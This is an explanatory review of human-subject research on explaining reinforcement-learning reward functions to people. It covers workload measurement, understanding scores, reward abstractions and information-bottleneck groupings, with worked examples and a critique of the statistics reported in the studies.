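In the original procedure, each rating runs from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more load. For each of the 15 pairs of the six items, the person then picks the item that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick an item becomes its weight. Many researchers skip this step and average the six ratings.

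The choice can make a big difference for a task like reading an explanation. Suppose someone gives these invented answers:

| Item | Rating | Times picked |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 3 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 |
| Frustration | 20 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

The weighted score is 56, but the simple average is 40, partly because the simple average counts physical demand as much as mental demand. Researchers also change the scale. Muslimani and colleagues used ratings from 1 to 7 and added questions about confidence and the usefulness of the information provided, so their workload figures aren't comparable with scores out of 100.

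People also use rating scales differently, and one person may report a high workload whatever they are doing. Sanneman and colleagues accounted for this by having each participant rate two scenarios and using a statistical model that gave each participant their own baseline. Participants also had to rank features and plan a path in each scenario, so the ratings probably reflect the effort of doing these tasks as well as reading the explanation.

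A more objective approach is to measure performance, often while the person also does a second task. For example, someone could study the coffee robot's weights while pressing a button whenever a light comes on. If they react more slowly with forty weights to read than with four, the longer list probably takes more of their attention.

The second task has to compete for the same mental resources as the task being measured. According to the *multiple resource model*, a prominent theory of workload, people have separate pools of mental capacity, for example for different forms of information and different kinds of response. A person might therefore read a difficult chart and listen for a spoken word without much interference. A researcher who used only the listening task could wrongly conclude that the chart was easy.

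Physiological measures include heart rate, skin properties and eye movements. They don't depend on people's opinions of their own workload, and researchers can record them throughout a task. However, Sanneman and colleagues note that these measures tend to be more invasive and are hard to use outside experiments.

### When understanding scores mislead

A person can know the weights and still plan badly. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards, to choose between pairs of reward functions. The agent moved around a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. It was supposed to be hungry as little as possible, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. The reward depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty.

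Seeing all the weights clearly wasn't enough for participants to reliably pick the better reward function, even when the functions were this short. Those who saw only the functions and the domain expert's ranking of example paths picked correctly 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. One participant said it was very hard to look at a reward function and guess what would happen. The task was hard partly because "better" meant producing an agent that learned faster and performed better, which is harder to predict than the best path under a known reward function.

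A test that requires less planning would help to show whether someone has misunderstood the reward function or just can't work out its consequences. Preference elicitation partly does this, but a single choice reveals little. People could also rank several paths as they think the agent would, and their ranking could be compared with the true one.

Muslimani and colleagues developed a score of this kind, based on Kendall's tau-b, to check whether a reward function matches an expert's preferences. In their example, a reward function gives 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing is worth 4 on average, so the function ranks that gamble above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs of these four options, which gives a score of (5 − 1) / 6, or about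 0.67. In the grid task, scores based on 12 paths correlated highly with scores based on 1,200, so participants might not have to rank many paths.

People can also find a good path by luck. In one experiment by Sanneman and colleagues, participants had to collect samples whose value depended on their colour. Some chose the best path even when the explanation contained no useful information. This may be why best demonstration scores in that experiment were not clearly related to the quality of the explanation. The layout may also have contributed, because participants saw the values on a separate colour chart and had to transfer them to the grid.

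One remedy is to compare each score with the average score of random paths. If random paths average 0.6, a participant who scores 0.75 has covered 0.15 of the 0.4 between chance and a perfect score, or about 38%. Researchers can also ask for paths in several situations, since a participant is less likely to guess well in all of them.

Using several situations also helps when different reward functions produce the same behaviour in one of them. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and Niekum, 2020) defines a robot as aligned with a person in a given environment if every policy that is best under the robot's reward function is also best under the person's, even if the weights differ.

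A reward function that is zero everywhere shows why the word "every" matters. All policies are equally good under this function, so the best policies include the person's preferred one and all the terrible ones. Likewise, a participant who thinks the robot's reward is zero everywhere might happen to draw the right path. Someone who overestimates the value of a medical kit may predict the rescue robot's behavior correctly in one building and wrongly in another.

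A person may also understand the reward function but get a low best demonstration score because they are mistaken about how the world works. For example, someone may know that the rescue robot avoids damage but not that rubble damages it, and so draw a path through the rubble.

Experimental evidence indicates that this kind of mistake affects what people teach agents. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, ran a randomised trial with 211 people using a simulated grid. They first gave participants an understanding of how the grid worked, then used written instructions to change that understanding. Participants' beliefs about the grid influenced how they chose between paths, corrected the agent's path and decided whether to switch the agent off.

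Standard reward learning methods assume that the person and the agent understand the world in the same way, so they can mistake a false belief for a preference. If a person wrongly thinks a corridor is dangerous and keeps steering the robot away from it, the robot may conclude that they dislike the corridor. Shaheen and colleagues studied feedback, not explanations, but the same confusion can affect preference elicitation and best demonstration, which both depend on what people think will happen. It is less likely to affect feature ranking.

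Researchers can reduce the risk by testing people's knowledge of the environment first. Muslimani and colleagues gave participants a description of the grid, a quiz and a chance to play the game before showing them any reward functions.

### When people's own ratings mislead

One of the six NASA-TLX ratings is how well people think they performed, so someone who confidently misunderstands an explanation may report a lower workload than someone who notices that it is confusing. A low workload score is therefore a good sign only if the person also understood the explanation.

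In the study by Muslimani and colleagues, workload fell as performance improved. When participants also saw a score showing how well each reward function matched the expert's preferences, they picked the better function 93% of the time instead of 65%, and their average workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96. When they saw a chart as well, they picked the better function 95% of the time and their average workload was 1.83. Ten of the 11 participants said that one of these two versions improved their understanding of the reward functions the most.

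That last result may not reflect understanding, because a participant could have chosen the function with the higher score without understanding either one. The ratings show that people found the score helpful, but only a separate test could show whether they had learned anything about the rewards.

People's preferences can also differ from what makes a team successful. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports on 241 people who played the cooperative card game Hanabi with AI partners. The team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than other measures such as how varied the AI's actions were and how well it played with other AI agents. The study didn't involve reward explanations, but it suggests that satisfaction is not a substitute for performance.

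*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a large study of how explanations affect the way people and agents work together, introduced an explainability questionnaire whose results correlated with measures of teamwork.

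## Do abstractions keep understanding while lowering workload?

Abstractions seem to preserve some understanding while lowering workload. The most direct evidence comes from a comparison that Sanneman and Shah planned in 2021 and published the next year as *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*. In complex settings, abstractions were associated with lower workload and better participant ratings. They also supported understanding better than every other approach except giving people the reward information directly.

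### Full information still worked

Sanneman and Shah used scenarios whose reward functions had different numbers of features. As one would expect, participants reported more workload and understood the reward function less well when it had more features. More surprisingly, direct reward information was effective at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information was associated with higher workload.

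The participants coped with a long list of weights, though they had to work harder. This weakens the simplest argument for abstractions, which is that people can't cope with such a list. If someone has an hour at a desk to check a reward function, these results give little reason to hide any of it from them. An abstraction makes more sense for someone who needs their attention for something else, a situation Sanneman studied by varying the numbers of simultaneous tasks and of agents.

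The paper's abstract gives the direction of each effect but no sample sizes or effect sizes, so readers can't tell from it how much understanding people lost for a given reduction in workload. A designer might accept slightly worse understanding for half the workload, but not much worse understanding for a slightly lower workload.

It makes sense that the benefit shows up in complex settings, where abstraction saves the reader more effort. Merging twenty features into five removes 180 pairwise comparisons between weights, while merging four into two removes only five. With only four features, the reader saves little effort and still has to learn what the groups mean.

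The tests may explain part of the advantage of direct information. As with the rescue robot's two groups, people can understand an abstraction perfectly and still lose marks because they don't know how the features within a group compare. If someone's job never requires them to distinguish between fuel and damage, a low score exaggerates what they have lost. The result also depends on the particular groups, which people made by hand, and worse groups could have reduced understanding further.

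Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. Other researchers have tested the assumptions behind the result, mostly using explanations of an agent's decisions or behaviour. Their experiments can't show that reward abstractions work, but they do show when extra information is worth the effort and when a shorter explanation doesn't reduce effort.

### More information helps, but not everywhere

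*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) added workload results to the experiment first published as *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. The 124 participants were not computer science students and had never taken an AI course. They watched an agent control a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did.

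One group also saw reward bars, which chart the reward decomposition across six sources, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. Another group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's estimates. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). But people may not have needed both, because when the researchers pooled the groups, those who had seen reward bars scored significantly better than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The difference for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

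The reward bars also helped people notice a flaw in the agent. It predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was about to attack an enemy. Only eight participants understood this, and all eight had seen reward bars.

But the extra understanding took effort. People who saw reward bars reported mental demand about half a standard deviation higher than those who saw only saliency maps. Seeing both explanations increased how pressed for time people felt by more than the sum of the two explanations' separate effects.

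At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations also made the worst predictions, and the group with neither made the best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to weigh several factors and guessed wrong.

Reward bars were more useful when the agent did something counterintuitive. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, even if a tank was threatening a friendly city. At all three decisions involving enemy tanks, people who had seen reward bars predicted its choice better than those who hadn't.

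So more information improved people's general account of the agent but made some of their specific predictions worse. This fits Sanneman and Shah's finding that fuller information takes more effort, but it also means the best amount of information depends on which question the person has to answer, and a single average for understanding can hide that difference.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) found less benefit from combining explanations. One experiment used a simulated car on a highway and had 127 participants, and another used the game *Ms. Pacman* and had 159. Participants had to say which of two reward sources an agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent between them.

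Some participants saw reward bars for a few situations. The researchers chose the situations either at random or with a policy summary method that picks out decisive moments. Other participants saw short videos of the same situations without the bars.

Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both experiments. Choosing decisive moments helped in *Ms. Pacman* when people saw only videos, but it gave no significant overall improvement once they had reward bars. Septon and colleagues didn't measure workload, so they couldn't tell whether the bars took more effort to use than the videos.

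Some priorities were hard to identify whatever people saw. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw reward bars for decisive moments identified its priorities correctly 55% of the time, and those who saw bars for random moments did so 44% of the time. With videos alone, people were correct 26% and 18% of the time, both below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. The confidence intervals for the two groups with bars overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

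I think this mildly favors abstractions. Merging features with similar weights loses little accuracy, and people find these features the hardest to rank. An abstraction that merges them may therefore hide a distinction that many readers would have missed anyway. To test this, researchers would have to compare the abstraction with a direct list of the weights, which Septon and colleagues didn't show to anyone.

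*Ms. Pacman* also shows that a complete list of rewards can mislead. In the basic reward function, a normal pill is worth 1 point, a power pill 5 and a ghost at least 20. The agent concentrates on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them, but a reader who saw only the list might expect it to hunt ghosts. Merging the two kinds of pill into "food" would shorten the list but not correct this mistake. The reader also needs to know how often the agent can earn each reward.

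### Shorter explanations aren't always easier

Many researchers expect shorter explanations to take less effort. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) predicts this for explanations that cover only the difference between what an agent did and what the user expected. BDI agents are software agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested a similar idea in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* Participants first memorised how a character called Alice moves through a maze. She goes up in one half and down in the other, and stays still if something blocks her way. Participants then had to predict a different agent's moves using a decision tree, a diagram in which the answer to each question leads to another question or to an action.

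A complete tree showed the agent's action in every situation. A contrastive tree showed the action only where it differed from Alice's and otherwise showed that the agent did the same as Alice. Small trees had four or five endpoints and large ones had nine or ten. For each combination of sizes, participants used both kinds of tree.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Response time | Perceived difficulty |
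|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete felt easier |
| Small | Large | Complete was faster | Complete felt easier |
| Large | Large | Complete was faster | No significant difference |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The last row is the most relevant to abstractions. The contrastive tree was about half the size of the complete tree, but people weren't significantly faster with it and didn't find it significantly easier. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that remembering Alice's rule may have taken extra effort. Accuracy didn't differ significantly in any of the four cases.

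This result has limits. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 people they recruited for failing the practice questions, so the rest were probably better than average at reading decision trees. Even the large trees fitted on one screen, and Narayanan and colleagues think contrastive explanations might do better when compared with much larger ones. But the basic problem applies to abstractions too. A shorter list takes more memory to use if the reader has to keep remembering that "help given" means victims plus medical kits.

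Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured more directly how much harder new concepts make an explanation to use. They gave people sets of rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The six experiments included 367 people after exclusions. The explanations varied in how many lines they had, how many concepts they used, and how often they repeated the same conditions.

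Each additional concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while each additional line added about one second. Repeating conditions made little difference. None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, probably because the researchers told people to put accuracy before speed. People who find an explanation difficult can still answer correctly if they take longer.

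Lage and colleagues also tried naming each concept and defining it once, as a designer might do in an abstraction. They expected this to save time compared with writing the concept out wherever it was needed, but people were about 8 seconds slower with named concepts in the meal experiment and 13 seconds slower in the medicine experiment. The researchers suggest that the extra definitions may have made the explanation harder to scan.

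This result is a warning for anyone designing abstractions, but the experiment made named concepts unusually hard to use. Each question was about a different alien, so people couldn't get used to a set of concepts, and they had to check every definition to reach the answer. By contrast, someone who reads that the rescue robot values "help given" at 8 can often use that number without working through the original weights.

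Familiar concepts should lower workload further. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are three items to someone who knows of the CIA, FBI and NSA but nine to someone who doesn't. A reward abstraction is more likely to reduce workload if its groups already mean something to the reader. If they don't, the reader still has a list of weights and must also learn what the groups mean.

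### Leaving things out and simplifying them

A short explanation can omit part of a system or simplify all of it. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues separately varied *completeness* (how much of the system an explanation covers) and *soundness* (how truthful each part of the explanation is).

By these definitions, the rescue robot's feature subset is sound but incomplete, while its abstraction is less sound but covers more of the reward function.

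Kulesza and colleagues studied a program that recommended songs by combining the results of 100 decision trees. Each of the 17 participants received one of four explanations:

- a truthful explanation that covered the whole program;
- a truthful explanation that covered less of it;
- an explanation that covered the whole program but attributed each song choice to a single feature, such as loudness;
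- an explanation that was moderately truthful and moderately complete.

The researchers expected the moderate version to best balance information and simplicity, but most of the people who received it scored among the lowest on understanding. Three of the four highest scores came from people with the truthful, complete version, and the group with the complete but heavily simplified version had the second-highest average. People who received the truthful but incomplete version did badly, and some seemed to concentrate on one complicated page and neglect the rest.

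Kulesza and colleagues concluded from their music study that completeness matters more than soundness. If that is also true of reward functions, merging features is better than dropping them, which fits Sanneman and Shah's finding that only direct information did better than abstractions. But the music study had only four or five people in each group, so its results are merely suggestive.

It also shows how simplification can go wrong. People who received the heavily simplified version trusted it least, and very low soundness was associated with more mental demand. One participant couldn't understand why loudness kept coming up and nothing else did. The rescue robot's abstraction could cause similar confusion. Readers would have to work out whether the robot, the explanation or their own understanding was wrong, which could take as much effort as the abstraction was supposed to save.

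People don't always prefer simpler explanations. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants rated explanations that included how agents' tasks depended on one another above a baseline method's, even though the fuller explanations could be more complex. The baseline could leave out shared dependencies, so people had to piece the information together themselves.

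### Why the workload results disagree

Much of the disagreement over whether explanations raise or lower workload comes from comparing them with different things.

When Muslimani and colleagues added a score showing how well each reward function matched an expert's preferences, participants no longer had to judge the match themselves, and their workload fell. In the tank game, at least 75% of participants who saw no explanation predicted correctly at four of the 14 decisions, and for easy decisions like these, an explanation mostly adds to what people have to read.

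*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* compared abstractions with other explanations, including fuller ones. An abstraction can take less effort than a full list of weights but more than no explanation at all, so the claim that abstractions lower workload is incomplete unless it includes what the person would otherwise have had to read or work out.

Workload also combines different kinds of effort. Anderson and colleagues distinguish the effort of the problem itself, the effort of learning and applying an explanation, and wasted effort such as hunting for missing information. A good explanation may add learning and applying effort while reducing wasted effort. Questionnaires such as NASA-TLX mostly measure the total, so two equally good explanations can move the score in opposite directions if one replaces a longer search.

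Some experiments may find no effect on cognitive load because people don't do the extra work. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), participants who had to analyse mistaken examples or explain their reasoning while learning how a robot behaved didn't report significantly higher cognitive load than the others. Some gave very short or even nonsensical explanations, so they may not have tried very hard. The researchers also measured load by asking whether learning the game strategy was taxing, so participants may not have counted the effort of answering the questions.

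*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people worked with an agent that sets itself high-level goals before choosing actions. Cognitive load didn't differ significantly between people with and without explanations, but small experiments like this one can miss real effects. Performance tended to be worse with explanations, so the researchers suggest that explanations may have made teamwork less smooth without making people think harder.

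That interpretation relies heavily on a null result from 38 people. The difference in performance was 0.59 standard deviations but wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.087). That difference is slightly larger than the effect of reward bars on mental demand in the tank game, which was 0.54. An experiment of this size could easily have missed a real effect that large.

The coffee-robot study by Merker and colleagues was even smaller, so its workload scores don't rule out a moderate effect either. There may also have been little effect to find, because naming one feature adds much less than listing all the weights.

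Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that people's accuracy at identifying an agent's reward function did not correlate with how easy they found an explanation or how well they thought they understood it. The 100 participants had to work out which of four reward functions a *Ms. Pacman* agent was following, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. Participants were 53% accurate with videos of the agent in similar situations, 35% with a summary of the rewards it expected, and 29% and 23% with the other two explanations.

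The reward summary worked mainly for one goal, losing a life as quickly as possible, because only that goal had negative rewards. People recognised it about half the time but were close to chance on the others. They could use a simple cue, but had trouble linking the amount and timing of future rewards to a goal. Sanneman and Shah's result is more convincing because they measured understanding separately from whether people liked abstractions and thought them easy. Without those measures, the reward summary findings would be a good reason to doubt that abstractions work.

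Finally, the effort of taking in information can depend on how it is presented. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people who opened details step by step took in much more content than people who received summaries but reported similar cognitive load. People who received all the details at once didn't consistently produce better critiques than those with summaries. A designer could present a reward function step by step too, starting with "help given" and "losses" and letting the reader open each group to see the original weights. The experiment was about training data, not rewards, but it suggests that people may not always have to choose between an abstraction and the full list.

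## Can the best abstraction be computed?

A program can compute groups to replace the hand-made ones in Sanneman and Shah's comparison, if it has the reward function and the problem is small. Sanneman and colleagues did this with the information bottleneck, tested the resulting explanations in two experiments, and published the final version in 2024. On the whole, people understood the reward better when the groups predicted it more accurately, and reported more workload when the groups carried more detail.

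### What the information bottleneck optimises

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) describes a way to compress a signal without losing the part that matters. Speech is one of its examples. A transcript takes up far less space than a recording and keeps every word, but it's little use for identifying the speaker by voice. The choice of what to discard therefore depends on what the result is for. The method represents that use as a second quantity that the compressed signal should help to predict.

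For a reward abstraction, that quantity is the reward. Call the features of a state X, its reward Y, and the group that the abstraction puts it in Z. Sanneman and colleagues look for the groups that maximise

I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

Both terms count bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when the two answers are equally likely. I(Y;Z) is the *informativeness*, the number of bits the group reveals about the reward. I(X;Z) is the *complexity*, the number of bits about the original features that the abstraction keeps:

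I(X;Z) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_z p(z|x) log₂ [p(z|x) / p(z)]

Here p(x) is the probability of a state, p(z|x) is the probability that the abstraction puts that state in group z, and p(z) is the overall probability of the group. If every state belongs to exactly one group, the formula reduces to −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z). The complexity is then 1 bit for two equally likely groups, 2 bits for four and 3 bits for eight. It is lower when the groups are unequal. For example, if one group covers three quarters of the states and the other covers the rest, the complexity is 0.81 bits, because the reader could usually guess the group.

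To judge the finished abstractions, Sanneman and colleagues use *distortion* rather than informativeness. It is the average squared error that remains when someone predicts the reward from the group alone:

D = (1/n) Σᵢ (ŷ(zᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of states, yᵢ is the true reward of state i, and ŷ(zᵢ) is the best prediction for the group containing state i, which is the group's average reward.

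β sets the penalty for each bit of information the abstraction keeps. When β is zero, extra detail carries no penalty, so merging has no benefit. As β rises, the method merges more. Tishby and colleagues multiply the informativeness term by β instead, so in their version a higher β gives more detail. Existing programs may use either convention, so it is worth checking which one a program follows.

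### An example with eight cells

Suppose an agent moves among eight equally likely cells with rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The table compares six ways to group the cells.

| Grouping | Complexity (bits) | Informativeness (bits) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 0 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Low half and high half | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Four groups, one for each reward | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Eight groups, one for each cell | 3 | 2 | 0 |
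| Two groups, each holding 0, 1, 4 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 0s with 5s, and 1s with 4s | 1 | 1 | 4.25 |

With one group, the reader's best guess for every cell is the average, 2.5. That guess is off by 2.5 for half the cells and by 1.5 for the others, which gives a distortion of 4.25. Splitting the cells into a low half and a high half lets the reader guess 0.5 or 4.5, so every guess is off by 0.5. This first bit removes about 94% of the distortion. The second bit removes the rest, and a third removes nothing because it only separates cells with the same reward.

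The fifth grouping also requires 1 bit, but both of its groups average 2.5, so the reader has more to learn and predicts no better than before.

The last grouping shows why distortion is the better measure. Knowing the group rules out half of the possible rewards, so it gives a full bit of informativeness, the same as the low and high halves. But both groups average 2.5 again, so the distortion is still 4.25. In the preprint of their paper, Sanneman and colleagues explain that informativeness doesn't reflect that some prediction errors are worse than others. For example, mistaking a 0 for a 5 counts no more than mistaking a 4 for a 5.

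This is a problem for the original formula as well as for the evaluation. Sanneman and colleagues expect the formula to group features with similar rewards, but in this example it gives the last grouping the same score as the sensible one. One way to fix this is to treat each reward as slightly uncertain, so that 4 and 5 overlap more than 0 and 5 do.

### Why β can't always select the abstraction

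In the same example, no value of β makes the split into low and high halves the single best abstraction. That split scores 1 − β, while one group scores 0 and four groups score 2 − 2β. Four groups score highest when β is below 1, one group scores highest when β is above 1, and all three tie when β is exactly 1. A designer who gradually increased β would therefore go from four groups directly to one.

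*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) proves that this happens whenever the first quantity completely determines the second. The result applies directly here because features completely determine the reward in any ordinary reward function. The paper also shows that a little randomness doesn't help much.

Their second result is that at every level of complexity, some useless abstraction scores as well as any other. For the eight cells, imagine an explanation that randomly shows either a cell's exact reward or a blank, each half of the time. On average it has 1 bit of complexity and 1 bit of informativeness, so it ties with the split into low and high halves. But no user would want this explanation, and its distortion is 2.125, compared with 0.25 for the split.

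Using distortion in the formula solves both problems here. Tishby and colleagues describe this older approach, called *rate distortion theory*, which minimises

complexity + λ × distortion

where λ is the number of bits worth spending to reduce the squared error by one. One group now costs 4.25λ, the halves cost 1 + 0.25λ and the four groups cost 2. If every cell has to belong to exactly one group, the halves are the best choice for any λ between 0.25 and 4. Tishby and colleagues objected to rate distortion theory because someone has to choose an error measure first, and for speech nobody knows the right one. For rewards, squared error is at least a reasonable start, though the rescue robot's "help given" shows that a low average error can still reverse an important choice.

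These problems don't undermine the experiments. Sanneman and colleagues generated abstractions of varying complexity, measured each one's complexity and distortion, and compared those measurements with people's scores.

### Do people already compress information this way?

Language provides part of the motivation for using the information bottleneck. The word "crimson" conveys more about a colour than "red" does, but a language with more colour words is more complex. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) examined how speakers of American English and of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips. For each language, they calculated how complex its colour words were and how accurately a listener could recover the intended colour.

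All of the languages came close to the theoretical limit. For languages the researchers had left out when fitting the model, the average gap from the limit was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an alternative model that measured complexity by counting common colour words. The efficient systems that the model generated divided up the colours much as the real languages did, and varying β alone accounted for much of the difference between languages. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) reports similar efficiency in names for containers, so the finding isn't limited to colour.

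The method suits colours because the model represents each one as a fuzzy region of colour space. The regions for similar colours overlap, so those colours can sensibly share a name. Exact rewards don't overlap unless someone adds fuzziness to them.

This research makes it plausible that people are comfortable with efficient groupings, but it's weak evidence about explanations. Colour words develop over generations and speakers learn them over years, while the reader of an explanation may have a minute to learn what its groups mean. The calculations also assume that listeners make the best possible inference from each word and never mishear it, which *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) points out isn't always realistic. Readers of reward explanations make mistakes, so Sanneman and colleagues had to test actual readers.

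### The grid experiment

In the first experiment, each square of a five-by-five grid had a reward between −1 and 1. The *Manhattan grid* had one square worth 1, and the reward fell by 0.33 with each step away from it, so neighbouring squares had similar rewards. In the *random grid*, every reward was random, so a good square could be next to a very bad one.

People saw a heat map that divided the grid into one to eight groups and showed each group's average reward. If every map had used the best available groups, more complexity would always have meant less distortion, and the researchers couldn't have separated the effects of complexity and distortion. So they also made misdirected maps, for which the program grouped squares as though the reward were the column or row number, producing vertical or horizontal strips. The strips showed accurate averages, but the squares within a strip could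 have very different rewards.

We can use the published reward values to compare two ways of dividing the Manhattan grid. Dividing it into its five columns takes 2.32 bits and leaves a distortion of about 0.11. Dividing it into two groups, the squares within two steps of the best square and all the others, is both simpler and more accurate, taking 0.99 bits and leaving a distortion of about 0.07.

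Fifty-one people took the survey online. The researchers excluded six who failed attention checks or left answers incomplete. The remaining 45 were enough for three people to see each of the 15 maps for each grid (three ways of grouping at five levels of complexity). Participants first studied worked examples, then answered questions about one map of each grid. They ranked all 25 squares, with ties allowed, for the feature ranking score, and chose the best nine-square path from the start to the goal for the best demonstration score. They also rated their workload on the NASA-TLX.

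### The colour experiment

The second experiment used 122 colours instead of squares. For the continuous reward, a colour's reward was the amount of blue in it, from 0 to 1. For the discontinuous reward, the researchers divided the blue scale into eight equal ranges and gave them rewards in a jumbled order. Two almost identical shades, with blue amounts of 0.124 and 0.126, had rewards of 0.5 and −0.5.

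This time the misdirected maps grouped colours by how red they were, or by the blue-based reward that the participant wasn't being tested on. In one of the red maps, the two groups had average blue values of 0.43 and 0.47, so learning which colours belonged to which group was almost pointless. (The procedure section of the published paper swaps the grouping targets of the two experiments, but its appendix has them the right way round.)

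Participants ranked a set of colours by importance and planned a robot's path through a grid of coloured samples to collect the most valuable ones. Forty-seven people completed the survey, and the researchers excluded two, again leaving 45.

### What the experiments found

The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls as another rises. A value of −1 would mean that higher distortion always went with a lower score.

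| Reward | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Continuous colour | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
| Discontinuous colour | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

Sanneman and colleagues state that all the correlations reported without a p-value were significant at the 0.001 level. Distortion was correlated with feature ranking under all four rewards, but with the quality of people's paths only in the grids.

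The evidence on workload is weaker, because only the random grid produced a significant correlation on its own. With 45 people, a standard two-sided test would give p-values of about 0.11 and 0.24 for the two colour correlations, so those correlations are probably weaker evidence than the reported values suggest.

Sanneman and colleagues then pooled the two rewards in each experiment. They fitted straight lines with a separate baseline for each participant.

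| Measure | Grid experiment | Colour experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ranking score | 0.35 − 0.92 × distortion | 0.34 − 0.70 × distortion |
| Best demonstration score | 1.02 − 2.19 × distortion | 0.73 − 1.11 × distortion (p = 0.12) |
| Workload | 79.80 + 33.50 × complexity | 156.23 + 39.43 × complexity |

The three effects in the grid experiment were significant at the 0.001 level. In the colour experiment, the effects on feature ranking and workload were significant at the 0.05 level, but the effect on best demonstration was not. Accounting for individual differences made the workload result clearer in both experiments.

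For the two maps of the Manhattan grid described earlier, the grid model predicts a path score of about 0.86 and a workload of about 113 with the two groups, compared with a score of about 0.77 and a workload of about 158 with the five columns. A designer usually has to give up some accuracy to reduce workload, but one who starts with badly chosen groups can improve both.

The workload figures don't follow the usual scale from 0 to 100. If they are the sum of six ratings out of 100, each extra bit raised the average rating by 5 to 7 points. Moving from one group to eight equal groups would then raise it by about 17 points in the grid experiment and 20 in the colour experiment, which is noticeable but not overwhelming.

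Workload differed more between the two experiments than it did with one additional bit. The colour model predicts a workload of 156 even for a single group, which conveys no information, while a grid map would need about 2.3 bits to reach that level. The participants and tasks were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the number of bits in an explanation accounts for only part of the effort it requires.

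### How much of the understanding result is built in?

A correlation of −0.97 is unusually strong for an experiment with people, and the ranking task helps explain it. Participants could rank the squares by reading the group values off the heat map in front of them. If the map showed one group, all the squares tied. With more groups, participants could put more pairs of squares in order. The score therefore depended heavily on the map, as long as participants could read it.

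The near-perfect correlation shows that participants could, but not that they would remember the reward function an hour later or could apply it to a new grid. The path scores are better evidence of understanding because participants had to use the map to plan. In the grids, those scores still fell clearly as distortion rose.

The size of the feature ranking scores is also hard to interpret. Seven groups are enough to reproduce the Manhattan grid exactly, so someone who copied the ranking from that map would score 1 under the published formula. Yet the pooled model predicts only 0.35 at zero distortion. Poor reading by participants is unlikely to explain this, because their scores were so consistent. The researchers may have divided by all 25 × 25 pairings of squares, which would give a perfect answer a score of about 0.40. That would barely affect the correlations, but a score of 0.35 would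 then not mean that people understood about a third of the reward function.

Another limitation is that the statistical models of understanding use only distortion as a predictor, and those of workload use only complexity. Sanneman and colleagues deliberately made maps with the same complexity and different distortion, so they could have put both predictors in the same model. This would have shown whether a misleading map also feels like more work, or whether extra groups confuse people even when they make the map more accurate.

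### Why the colour results were weaker

Sanneman and colleagues attribute the weak path results to the separate colour chart and to lucky guessing. They add that some colours may have been hard to tell apart.

Based on the pooled models, the display is a likelier explanation than luck, as people seem to have had trouble using even accurate colour maps. At zero distortion, the colour model predicts a path score of only 0.73, compared with 1.02 for the grids. Guessing can't lower scores when the map is accurate, though it can raise them when the map is useless.

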